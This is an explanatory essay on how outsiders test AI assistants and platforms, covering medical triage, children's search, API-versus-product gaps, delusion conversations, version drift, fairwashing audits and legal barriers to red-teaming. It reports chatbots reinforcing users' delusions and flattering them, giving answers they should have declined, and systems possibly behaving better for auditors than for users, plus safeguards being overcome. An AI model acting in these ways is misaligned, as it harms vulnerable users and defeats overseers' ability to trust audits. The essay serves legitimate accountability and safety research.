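Ramaswamy and colleagues published their test of ChatGPT Health in Nature Medicine in February 2026. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the team's medical school at Mount Sinai, calls the test the first independent safety evaluation of the product. It also gives OpenAI's figure that about 40 million people a day use ChatGPT Health for health information.

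The study's 960 responses came from only 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. If ChatGPT Health misjudges an asthma attack in a white man, it will probably misjudge the same attack in a Black woman, so the second response adds little information about how the tool handles other cases.

Statisticians describe this overlap with a number, ρ (rho). It is 0 if two responses to the same case are no more alike than responses to different cases, and 1 if all responses to the same case are identical. The responses then carry about as much information about the overall failure rate as

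n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where n is the number of responses and m is the number per case. With n = 960 and m = 16, the result is 960 if ρ is 0, about 113 if ρ is 0.5, and 60 if ρ is 1. Even 60 may be too many, because the cases were pairs built on only 30 scenarios.

The problem is most severe for the study's best-known finding, that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of emergencies 52% of the time. The 64 responses behind that figure came from just two scenarios, too few to estimate how often it misjudges emergencies in general. If the responses were independent, the margin of error would run from 39% to 64%. But if the study had included a third emergency, also with 32 responses, the overall rate would have been 34% if ChatGPT Health had got all of them right and 68% if it had got all of them wrong.

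The press release leaves this out. According to Mount Sinai, ChatGPT Health underestimated "more than half of cases" that doctors thought required emergency care, which sounds like a finding about many different emergencies. The press release does mention that the system did well in textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions.

Recommendations shifted when a friend or relative played down the symptoms. This finding is better supported than the 52% figure because it comes from comparing versions of the same case, though both come from only 30 scenarios.

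ChatGPT Health's errors on the asthma attack accounted for most of the 52%. In one version, it identified early signs of respiratory failure but advised waiting. It made the error in 28 of 32 versions, so a second attempt would be unlikely to correct it. Because the error is so consistent and asthma is common, OpenAI has reason to fix it even without an accurate overall failure rate.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found another fault in the alerts that direct users to a suicide crisis line. The alerts appeared more reliably in some lower-risk cases than when a user described a specific plan for self-harm. This is a fault whatever the mix of patients, because people in greater danger should not be shown fewer alerts. The team plans to test updated versions and to extend the research to children's care, medication safety, and languages other than English.

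### Google's AI search on children's accounts

In July 2026 Common Sense Media published an assessment of Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. Its testers ran more than 2,600 searches from accounts set up for users aged 11 and 15, with Google's SafeSearch filter on. The organisation concluded that the features pose "unacceptable risks" to children.

Some of Google's AI answers recommended a helpline for eating disorders that had been disconnected since 2023. Anyone could check this by calling the number, and even one such answer is too many. The AI answers also missed clear signs of suicidal thoughts and sometimes made things worse. The announcement uses the word "repeatedly" but gives no rate, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often a child in distress would encounter one.

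AI Mode completed all 180 homework assignments that the testers gave it, so it would probably complete at least 98% of similar ones. People disagree about whether this is a failure. An essay plan is useful to an adult who asks for one, but a child who hands in a finished answer may have learned nothing. Google could respond differently to children, at least on accounts that it knows belong to them.

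More than four in ten history questions got a substantially different answer from one search to the next. Testers can measure this without knowing the right answers, but it isn't an error rate, because two different accounts of why a war began may both be defensible. If the answers give different dates for the same battle, though, at least one is wrong. More than a quarter of the citations led to forums and social media posts. Whether that is a problem depends on the question, but an 11-year-old may not know that a forum post deserves less trust than an encyclopedia.

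Common Sense Media has interests that could bias it either way. It campaigns for stronger protection of children online, and alarming findings support that work. Its testing institute takes money from industry, including makers of some of the products it evaluates. The institute says it alone controls its results. The announcement doesn't name the funders, so readers can't tell from it whether Google or one of its competitors is among them.

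The organisation's strongest complaint, which applies whatever the failure rate, is that schools and parents can turn off the Gemini chatbot but not the AI answers in Google Search. In a Common Sense Media survey earlier in the year, 75% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used AI summaries in search results. The organisation wants Google to turn the features off by default for minors and give families and schools a setting to control them.

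### What an old test reveals about a new version

The companies have kept updating their assistants since these tests, sometimes before the results were published. The EBU's journalists graded answers from GPT-4o, then the default model in the free version of ChatGPT. By October 16, 2025, days before the EBU published its report, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with a version of GPT-5. Some journalists needed several hours to check a single answer, so a study of 3,000 answers is bound to take months.

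Updates do not always make an assistant more reliable. The EBU cites an analysis by NewsGuard in which chatbots declined to answer 31% of questions in August 2024 and none a year later. NewsGuard thinks this contributed to an increase in false answers, because a chatbot that answers every question also answers those it should have declined. An assistant may therefore seem more helpful after an update and mislead more people. A failure rate measured on an earlier version can be too high or too low for the current one.

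The type of failure found in a test may be a better guide to later versions than the failure rate. Journalists found in 2025 that assistants often cited pages that didn't support their claims. In 2026, with newer models, Suzgun and colleagues traced most errors to a failure to find the right page, and Xu and colleagues found that 11% of the claims in AI Overviews lacked support in the cited pages. These tests used different products, questions and judges, so the weakness in finding and citing sources probably isn't limited to one version. Google could fix the disconnected helpline number quickly, though, so it would be unfair to assume months later that the fault remained. Safeguards against deliberate misuse are another weak point. The US Government Accountability Office covertly tested four of the most used assistants in spring 2026 and found that it could overcome their safeguards, according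 to its report *Artificial Intelligence*.

Only repeating the test can settle whether a particular fault has gone. Ramaswamy and colleagues could reuse their 60 cases, because a severe asthma attack will still be an emergency next year. If the cases are public, though, a company could train its system to handle them without improving much on other cases. News questions, by contrast, go out of date. The right answer to "Who is the Pope?" changed weeks before the EBU's test began.

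*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that is easier to repeat. It has 3,135 questions, about a third of them on current events, and the team replaces roughly 500 every month. Journalists and policy specialists wrote the grading rules and graded a sample of answers, and AI judges apply the rules to the rest. The team also measured how closely the experts agreed, which the EBU did not report. Their agreement on the type of source an answer cited was 0.83, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

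AI judges make frequent testing affordable, but they also make errors. On the type of source, the AI judge scored 0.75 out of 1 against the experts' final decisions, on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms. The judges also run on OpenAI's models, and such a test has to grade OpenAI's own assistants. This is a reason to check the judge on each company's answers separately, though it doesn't prove favouritism.

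Results from different tests can't simply be combined to show a trend, because a change in the grading rules can look like a change in the product. Wilde and colleagues' *NewsBench* excludes answers that cite no sources from its sourcing score, whereas the EBU counts them as significant failures. Under the *NewsBench* rule, the 42% of Gemini's answers that had no direct link could have dropped out of the sourcing score, and Gemini might have looked much better without any update.

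## Is the system being tested the one people use?

Many published tests of AI assistants describe a system the public never used, because the researchers sent their questions through an API, while nearly everyone else types into an app or a website. Testers who use the app may still get a different system from other users if the company changes it without changing its name or gives different users different versions. A company that recognises testers could also make its system behave better for them than for the public.

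### API scores and product scores

In spring 2026 Wang and colleagues put the same questions to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both the API and the product, within seconds of each other. The questions came from nine benchmarks. Six of these test general abilities such as school mathematics and common sense, and contain 28,659 questions in total. The researchers sent at most 150 queries every three hours, so one account would have needed 24 days to ask each of these questions once. They instead used a selection of 858 and added samples from the other three benchmarks, which cover social bias, sycophancy and factual knowledge.

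They switched off memory and, where they could, web search. They ran each of the five trials in a clean browser without cookies and rotated the trials among several accounts. They also stripped links and formatting from the product's answers so that one program could mark both sets.

On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.2 points. Answers through the API were also 2.1 points more consistent, meaning two tries at the same question were more likely to be both right or both wrong.

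| System | Accuracy, API | Accuracy, product | Consistency, API | Consistency, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 85.7% | 83.3% | 95.0% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 88.9% | 84.3% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.8% | 76.1% | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.7% | 84.1% | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.7% | 87.3% | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fast | 90.4% | 86.1% | 97.1% | 96.1% |
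| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 90.6% | 88.7% | 96.8% | 95.2% |

GPT-5.4 Thinking did worse in ChatGPT than the older GPT-5.3 Instant did through the API. A customer who chose the newer model for its API score could have lost the whole advantage by using it in ChatGPT.

The gap varied a lot between benchmarks. The sycophancy benchmark uses posts by people asking whether they behaved badly, and pairs each with a rewritten version that reverses who was at fault. An assistant fails a pair if it sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 27% of pairs through the API and 56% through the chat interface. Leaving this benchmark out reduces the average gap to about 2.4 points. On three of the nine benchmarks, including social bias, GPT-5.3 Instant scored higher in ChatGPT than through the API.

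API tests were good at separating strong systems from weak ones but poor at ranking close rivals. On the factual benchmark, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, the API and the product ranked the seven systems almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. On a general knowledge test where every system scored between about 92% and 96%, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11.

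Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the product. Adding hidden instructions that people had extracted from the products and published made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the product's, but barely narrowed the accuracy gap. Across the 45 comparisons they could make, the average difference, regardless of whether the API or the product did better, fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the randomness of the answers had no significant effect on accuracy. Changing how long the models reasoned had a significant effect in only one of eight trials, where it was about two points. The published instructions may have been incomplete or out of date, so the real instructions could still explain part of the gap.

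The companies also don't disclose exactly which version of a model answers in the product. Wang and colleagues used documentation and the names on screen to match each product to the closest API version, so some of the gap between the two may come from bad matches. OpenAI also changed the tone of GPT-5.3 Instant on March 16, ten days after data collection began, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

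With these controls, the account has no memory, history or web search. That makes it easier to compare with the API, but it isn't the product most people use. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Angelina Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in which real users' ChatGPT and Gemini sessions gave different answers from the bare models to the same prompts. The 3.4 points therefore measure the gap between the API and a stripped-down product. The gap for an ordinary account could be larger, or search could reverse it on questions of fact.

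Other comparisons also show that results depend on whether a system is tested through its API or its consumer product, but the route that makes a system look better varies. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found systematic differences in how models moderate sensitive content through the two routes. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave seven models psychological questionnaires and got less hostile answers through the API, although one might expect the consumer product to have stronger safeguards. A simple correction, such as subtracting three points from every API score, therefore wouldn't work.

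### Fifty-six conversations about delusions

Benchmark questions usually take one message, but some of the most serious complaints about chatbots concern long conversations in which they encouraged a user's delusions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on such conversations, running each model both through the API and in ChatGPT. With 14 opening messages, this made 56 conversations of 20 turns each. In one opening message, the user has slept two hours and believes that lifts stop at whichever floor he thinks of. In another, the user suspects that secrecy about vaccine contracts hides something.

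Kimi K2, a Chinese language model, played a trusting user who would follow the chatbot into delusion but was not supposed to start it. For the ChatGPT conversations, research assistants copied the messages between the two models by hand. Two assistants then graded every reply for four harmful behaviours and four helpful ones, rating the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per reply.

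| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviour | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| of which reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| of which sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All helpful behaviour | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| of which suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-5 was much less harmful than GPT-4o in both the API and ChatGPT, but API testing overstated the improvement. Harmful behaviour fell by a factor of about 6.5 in the API and 3.3 in ChatGPT. Even in ChatGPT, GPT-5 remained sycophantic and rarely challenged users' beliefs.

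The gap between the routes is clear for GPT-4o. For GPT-5, chance could easily produce the difference in harmful behaviour with only 14 conversations per version, and the difference in helpful behaviour is suggestive but not conclusive.

One likely reason GPT-4o behaved better in ChatGPT than on the API is that other models wrote some of the replies. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced that ChatGPT had begun switching individual messages on sensitive topics to a reasoning model or GPT-5 (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the API also does this. If the switching explains the gap, the ChatGPT test was a good measure of what people who selected GPT-4o would get, though not of GPT-4o itself.

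Another possible cause is OpenRouter, the third-party service that Kirgis and colleagues used to reach the API. It passes requests on to many companies' models. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina stopped using OpenRouter for a different test because its results differed from those of the companies' own APIs by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale.

The two assistants agreed only modestly in their grading, with a correlation of 0.41 across individual behaviours and 0.52 for the harmful and helpful totals. They mostly agreed on whether a reply suggested outside help (0.68) but hardly at all on harmful advice (0.09), which one grader often recorded as reinforcing a delusion instead. GPT-5 also graded every reply, and the main results held whichever grader's scores the researchers used. Random disagreement largely averages out over 280 replies per version,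 so a fall from 7.40 to 2.26 is credible, but the small differences in harmful advice are not.

A shorter test could have given a misleading result. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o did so most often at the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5's rate started low and rose until near the end. A tester who stopped after four turns would have concluded that GPT-4o was better at this, although users may need the suggestion most once a delusion has taken hold.

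Kirgis and colleagues can't estimate how often real users have such conversations or how much these replies affect them. They didn't calibrate the simulated user against real people, and many real conversations run far longer than 20 turns. They also tested ChatGPT without its memory, which they suspect makes delusions worse.

### Same name, different behaviour

Kirgis and colleagues compared the API results for GPT-5, from early October 2025, with a run of the same 14 opening messages from mid-August, shortly after the model's launch. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, the helpful behaviour outweighed the harmful by a similar factor. Both ratios come from GPT-5's own grading. The research assistants' grades for October give a ratio of helpful to harmful behaviour of about 2.6. GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two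 runs, so a difference in how the researchers ran the test probably doesn't explain the reversal.

The likely cause is an update that OpenAI released on October 3 to make ChatGPT respond better to people in distress. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's rules rose from 27% before the update to 93% after it, on a deliberately difficult set of conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. Kirgis and colleagues used the API name "gpt-5-chat-latest", which points to whichever version ChatGPT is using, so the model changed while the name stayed the same.

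Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that safety testing is "practically for naught" if systems can change like this. The August result was accurate at the time, and repeating the test showed that the fault had become much less common. Companies also offer dated API versions, such as the March 5, 2026 version of GPT-5.4 that Wang and colleagues used, so other researchers can repeat a test on the same model. But testing a dated version doesn't show what ChatGPT will do after the next update. OpenAI removed both GPT-4o and GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, before the study of delusions appeared.

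OpenAI announced the October update, but outsiders learn about some changes late or not at all. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time on the standard setting. It also reduced it on the "Extended" setting by mistake, and didn't restore that setting until February 4. For more than three weeks, anyone who tested Extended reasoning in ChatGPT was testing a version OpenAI had not meant to offer. A company can also withdraw a bad version before outsiders have time to study it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, then withdrew it days later.

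Scarso and colleagues happened to be testing Grok, the assistant built into X, when its behaviour changed without official explanation. They asked assistants to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific credibility of a statement that used real evolutionary concepts to support the unfounded claim that migration erodes an ethnic group's genetic interests. In late October 2025, the web version of Grok 4 gave ratings from 10 to 92. Two weeks later, its ratings were all between 70 and 75, while the average rating through the API stayed at 24.8. The only public clue was a post, reposted by Elon Musk, that cited sources inside the company and discussed new hidden instructions.

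By February 2026 the default version had changed to Grok 4.1 Fast, and the gap had reversed. Answers through the API averaged 75. On the web, 13 of 15 answers were 0 and the other two were 40 and 42. Zero is arguably the right answer, but Scarso and colleagues interpret the zeros as a malfunction because they came without reasoning and one reply gave both 40 and 0. Fifteen tries on one statement can't show how Grok treats pseudoscience in general, but they do show that a single number for "Grok" would have been wrong for many of its users.

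Users in different places may get different answers on the same day. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models to sensitive questions, asked in 13 languages and from 12 locations, and found that moderation varied substantially with location. A tester in Virginia may therefore miss a refusal that users elsewhere see every day.

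Even one user can get different results by repeating a question. When GPT-5.4 Thinking answered the same question twice in ChatGPT, one answer was right and the other wrong about 9% of the time, and 22% of the time on one common-sense benchmark. If an assistant fails before an update and succeeds after it, a tester who tried only once each time can't tell whether it improved or got lucky.

AI systems can change after they are tested, so the tests need to be repeated. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AI Watchman, a public system that records which topics models refuse to discuss and how this changes over time. Wang and colleagues released their browser tool so that others could monitor the products in the same way. Regular tests can narrow down when a change happened, but they can't show whether the company changed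 the model, its instructions or a filter.

### When researchers get different data from users

So far, the differences have had either innocent explanations or causes that outsiders could not establish. But a company that expects a bad test result to bring a fine or a scandal has a motive to create a difference on purpose. Car makers have done this. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run cleaner when they detected an emissions test, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road.

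TikTok's research API shows how hard it is to tell deceit from poor engineering. The API gives researchers data about posts, such as view and share counts. Before the 2024 European Parliament elections, Philipp Darius and colleagues used it to collect the videos of European political parties. Darius (2024) recounts in *Researcher Data Access Under the DSA* that some of the numbers looked wrong, so the team scraped the same figures from TikTok's public website. The API had drastically underreported views and shares. Its figures for likes were nearly right, and its comment count included the number of times people had saved the video.

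TikTok repaired the API by July 2024, after the team complained. Darius suspects that the API was fetching numbers from an outdated or incorrect database, and blames a lack of incentive to assign engineers to a free service. Nothing in the account suggests that TikTok meant to mislead anyone, but a researcher who trusted the API would have underestimated the parties' reach during an election.

Later comparisons found other gaps. Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025) reported in *TikTok's Research API*, using scraping and data donated by users, that the API had apparently not worked fully for several months. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)*, recorded more than 4,000 posts that TikTok and Instagram recommended to two sock puppet accounts during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections. The companies' research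 tools returned only about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram ones. Some posts were missing because of the companies' rules on what researchers may see, such as Meta's minimum follower count. Though not deceptive, such a rule can hide small accounts that an algorithm has suddenly promoted to a large audience.

### What counts as fairwashing, and why one source can't reveal it

In the mathematical literature, fairwashing involves two systems. Call the system that users get *h* and the one that answers the auditor *g*. Suppose both decide whether to approve a loan, and the auditor measures fairness as

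μ = (share of women approved) / (share of men approved)

The lender passes if μ is at least some threshold τ, which American hiring guidelines set at 0.8. The lender is fairwashing if the system users get, *h*, fails (μ(*h*) < τ), and it shows the auditor another system, *g*, that passes (μ(*g*) ≥ τ) while claiming that *g* is the one users get.

Suppose the lender approves 50% of men but only 12% of women, so that μ is 0.24. To pass, it must appear to approve 40% of women. For every 100 women in the audit, it changes 28 of the 88 refusals to approvals. The lender's decisions on real applicants stay the same, so they notice nothing.

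*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, by Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, proves that an auditor who has only a lender's answers can't detect whether the lender manipulated them. If some set of answers would pass the audit, the lender can return that set, and a fair lender could have returned the same answers. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the lender can manipulate those answers too.

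The proof assumes that the company recognises the auditor's questions and knows what the auditor is measuring. This is easy when the auditor has to use a special API or announce the audit in advance, but much harder when the questions come from ordinary accounts and are mixed in with everyone else's. Auditors with access to a model's internals may have other ways to look for manipulation.

### Comparing two imperfect sources

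An auditor can expose the lender by comparing its answers in the audit with the decisions ordinary applicants receive, much as Imana and colleagues tested Meta's system by running their own adverts. A single contradiction would be enough if the records in the two sources matched perfectly, but they seldom do. For example, the audit API might list each applicant's gender, while the public website shows only a name.

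Garcia Bourrée and colleagues allow for such mismatches. In their example, the auditor guesses gender from the last letter of a first name, which is right 94.2% of the time for French names. Even an honest company will then appear to contradict itself in about 5.8% of comparisons. If the company has altered a share *m* of the compared answers, the expected rate of contradictions becomes

0.942*m* + 0.058(1 − *m*)

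With 100 comparisons, the auditor should see about six contradictions from an honest company and about 15 from one that altered a tenth of its answers. If the auditor flags any company with 11 or more contradictions, it will wrongly flag an honest one less than one time in 20.

The researchers tested the method in a simulation, using a model that predicted people's incomes and had a fairness ratio of 0.24. With 127 comparisons out of 750 queries, the auditor had a 70% chance of catching a company that altered just enough answers to pass. That is a good detection rate for a modest number of queries, but the audit would still miss nearly a third of such companies.

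The method works only if the company isn't also manipulating the second source, so the auditor has to look like an ordinary user. The auditor must also estimate the error rate of the matching from independent data, such as a census. If the company supplies that estimate, it can exaggerate the errors until its manipulation looks like noise.

The method needs adapting for AI assistants. Its mathematics deals with yes-or-no decisions, whereas an assistant writes prose and may word it differently each time. Wang and colleagues' results also show that an assistant's API and product can disagree without anyone trying to fool an auditor, so an auditor who assumed that they should match would accuse every company of deception. Comparing the two can establish that testers and users are getting different behaviour, but finding out why would take evidence from inside the company.

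### Using what the auditor already knows

Sometimes the auditor has no second source but knows many of the right answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditor who keeps a private set of cases with known answers, such as past borrowers who did or didn't repay. A lender that changes refusals to approvals to improve its fairness ratio will probably approve some people known to have defaulted. If it makes more errors on these cases than a competent lender should, the auditor suspects manipulation.

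The auditor's known answers have to stay secret, because a company that knows them can choose its own responses to look both fair and accurate. The method also assumes that the known answers are correct and that the company's real system is reasonably accurate. Otherwise, the auditor would accuse an honest company of cheating when it just had a poor model.

The method also can't detect anything if the known answers already satisfy the fairness measure. Suppose women in the auditor's records repaid exactly as often as men, so a lender would have no excuse for refusing them more often. A lender that unfairly refuses women would make its answers more accurate by approving more of them during the audit, and the auditor would see nothing suspicious.

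Garcia Bourrée and colleagues used American census records and photographs of celebrities to test how much unfairness a company could hide from an auditor. When the auditor set no limit on errors, a company could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. The researchers then gave the auditor up to 5,000 known answers. When the task was to recognise whether somebody was smiling, the difference a company could hide shrank towards zero. On harder tasks, including predicting who had a job, a company could still hide some of the difference however many answers the auditor had, because even honest models make many errors on such tasks and a dishonest company can pass off its altered answers as ordinary mistakes.

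## What stops outsiders from testing?

An auditor who suspects that a company treats testers better than users has to pose as a user, but terms of service commonly forbid the usual ways of doing so. Social media platforms typically ban fake accounts and scraping. AI companies ban many attempts to get past a model's safeguards. A company can enforce its terms by closing the tester's account or suing, and it can also stop supplying the data a study depends on.

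### Terms of service and closed accounts

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI companies. The terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the research that had exposed weaknesses in their models, such as work on jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards). The team also knew of people who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest research.

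Midjourney, which makes an image generator, closed accounts most often. One belonged to Reid Southen, an artist who had shown that the generator would reproduce images from well-known films. Midjourney suspended Southen repeatedly, without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and it blocked the credit cards and email addresses Southen would have needed to open new accounts.

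It is hard to say how much testing such measures prevent. Southen is one of the paper's authors. Longpre and colleagues withhold the details of most other suspensions to protect the people involved, so readers can't judge whether the companies had good reasons. The paper also draws on conversations with researchers who went ahead, and leaves out those who gave up. At a workshop in October 2024, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, said that real examples of deterred research would help the case for legal protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

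Plenty of testing still happens, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI often enforces its rules loosely. The terms may affect which tests researchers choose more than whether they test at all. Some pick milder subjects, such as text rather than shocking images. Many work on Meta's Llama models, which they can download and run without an account that anyone could close. That makes sense for the researchers, but it moves effort away from the products most people use.

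### Is it a crime to break a website's rules?

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the authorisation they have. For years researchers feared that this covered anyone who broke a website's terms. In 2016 Christian Sandvig and other academics sued the US government because they wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination using fictitious job seekers, and the websites' terms prohibited false profiles. In March 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under the CFAA. The judge then dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had to fear prosecution.

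The Supreme Court narrowed the federal anti-hacking law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had looked up a number plate in a police database for money. The court held that he had not exceeded authorised access, because he was allowed to use the database, even if not for that purpose. By the same reasoning, a researcher who is allowed to use a chatbot doesn't exceed authorised access by asking it questions that the company forbids. But the court left open whether a written policy alone, without a technical barrier, can put part of a computer off limits.

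Companies can still sue for breach of contract. In 2022 an appeals court decided that hiQ, a data company, had probably not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act also allows suits against people who bypass technical protections. Researchers asked for an exemption for testing AI systems. The government refused in October 2024, partly because most of the obstacles they described came from the companies' terms and account bans, which an exemption would not have removed.

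In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that had published critical reports on hate speech on the platform. X accused CCDH of breaching its terms of service by scraping posts and of reaching other data through someone else's login, and it blamed the reports for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish CCDH for its speech. Advertisers had reacted to the reports rather than the scraping, and X had not claimed that the reports were false and defamatory. X appealed the dismissal.

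CCDH won that round partly because California has a law that lets defendants end such suits early. A company that sued over something more closely tied to the testing, such as the cost of handling millions of automated requests, might do better. Even a weak suit means months of work and legal fees for a small organisation, which its leaders have to consider before starting a study.

### Two browser extensions and Facebook

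Facebook stopped a study of its political adverts without going to court. Researchers at New York University ran the Ad Observatory, for which thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political adverts Facebook showed them and its stated reasons for showing them. In October 2020, weeks before the US presidential election, Facebook told the researchers to stop. They carried on, and in August 2021 Facebook closed their personal accounts. This also cut off their access to its advert archive and to CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, so they lost data for other projects too.

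Facebook said that the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to it, and that the company was acting in line with a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The researchers replied that the only such people were advertisers, whose names were already on public adverts. Two days after Facebook closed the accounts, the FTC's acting head of consumer protection wrote to the company that the order did not prevent it from making exceptions for good-faith research. The order did not require Facebook to close the accounts, though the company may have had other privacy concerns.

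AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, ran the other study. About 1,500 volunteers had installed an extension that recorded their Instagram feeds, and early results suggested that Instagram favoured pictures of people showing bare skin. In May 2021 Facebook, which owns Instagram, told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its terms and might break European privacy law. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat of legal action and ended the project in July. Facebook denied threatening to sue. Both accounts could be honest, since a small organisation has to consider what a company of Facebook's size could do, even without an explicit threat.

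### Data that researchers used to have

Scraping mattered less when platforms gave researchers data willingly. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024 and replaced it with the Meta Content Library. The new tool includes some data CrowdTangle lacked, such as view counts, but researchers must apply for access, and most commercial newsrooms don't qualify. Twitter (now X) used to let academics collect up to ten million posts a month for free. It ended this in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, and offered paid packages instead. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) puts the price of equivalent access at $5,000 a month or more. By March 2026, researchers could get free data from X only in cases that fall under the DSA, according to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026).

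*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a general decline in researchers' access to platform data, citing X's prices, the end of CrowdTangle, and TikTok's "mysteriously incomplete and buggy" research API. Darius's team confirmed the TikTok API's errors by scraping, which a researcher who obeyed a ban on scraping could not have done.

Outsiders can usually study AI assistants without a company's data, but they need graders. A team needs 300,000 answers to be fairly sure of finding a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers. At one cent per question, collecting them costs $3,000. If a pharmacist takes two minutes to check each answer, grading takes 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, and costs $500,000 at $50 an hour. An AI judge would be far cheaper, but it needs computing time and raises false alarms that someone must check. The largest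 tests therefore use questions with short, checkable answers, while tests that rely on doctors' or journalists' judgement have to be much smaller.

Funding is also an obstacle. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes how researchers often need data before they can win a grant, but need a grant before they can afford the long process of applying for data. This problem is worst for junior and independent researchers.

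### What the companies are right about

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, used a personality quiz to collect data through Facebook. About 300,000 people took the quiz, but Facebook's rules at the time also let the app collect information about their friends. Kogan passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for privacy violations. After that, any company would hesitate to share records with someone just because they worked at a university.

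The privacy objection is strongest when the data concern people who never agreed to take part, like the friends of Kogan's quiz-takers. It applies somewhat to extensions that copy a volunteer's whole feed, because the feed contains other people's posts. It barely applies to a researcher who asks an assistant 1,000 invented questions from a new account, since no real user's data is involved. In a September 2026 conference talk, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said that platforms had called researchers untrustworthy with sensitive data while regularly selling such data to paying customers (reported in Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*). Paying customers can misuse data too, so a consistent privacy policy would also restrict sales.

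Telling researchers from attackers is a harder problem, and the companies didn't create it. A scientist testing whether an assistant will help a poisoner types what a poisoner would type, and the company can see the words and the account but not the purpose. If it stops closing the accounts of people who claim to be researchers, attackers will make the same claim. But if it makes no exceptions, it shuts out people who would have reported the fault, while attackers open new accounts. A research script that opens 50 accounts also looks much like a spammer's.

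### What a safe harbour would protect

Longpre and colleagues want AI companies to make two promises to people who test their systems in good faith. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue them. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and to reinstate any it closes by mistake.

Suppose a researcher gets an assistant to explain how to buy opioids without a prescription. Under the legal safe harbour, the company would treat the test as authorised access under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201 and waive any term that prohibited the test. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith. In return, the researcher would have to avoid harming users, report the fault promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.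 A researcher who came across anyone's private data would have to stop, report it and delete all copies.

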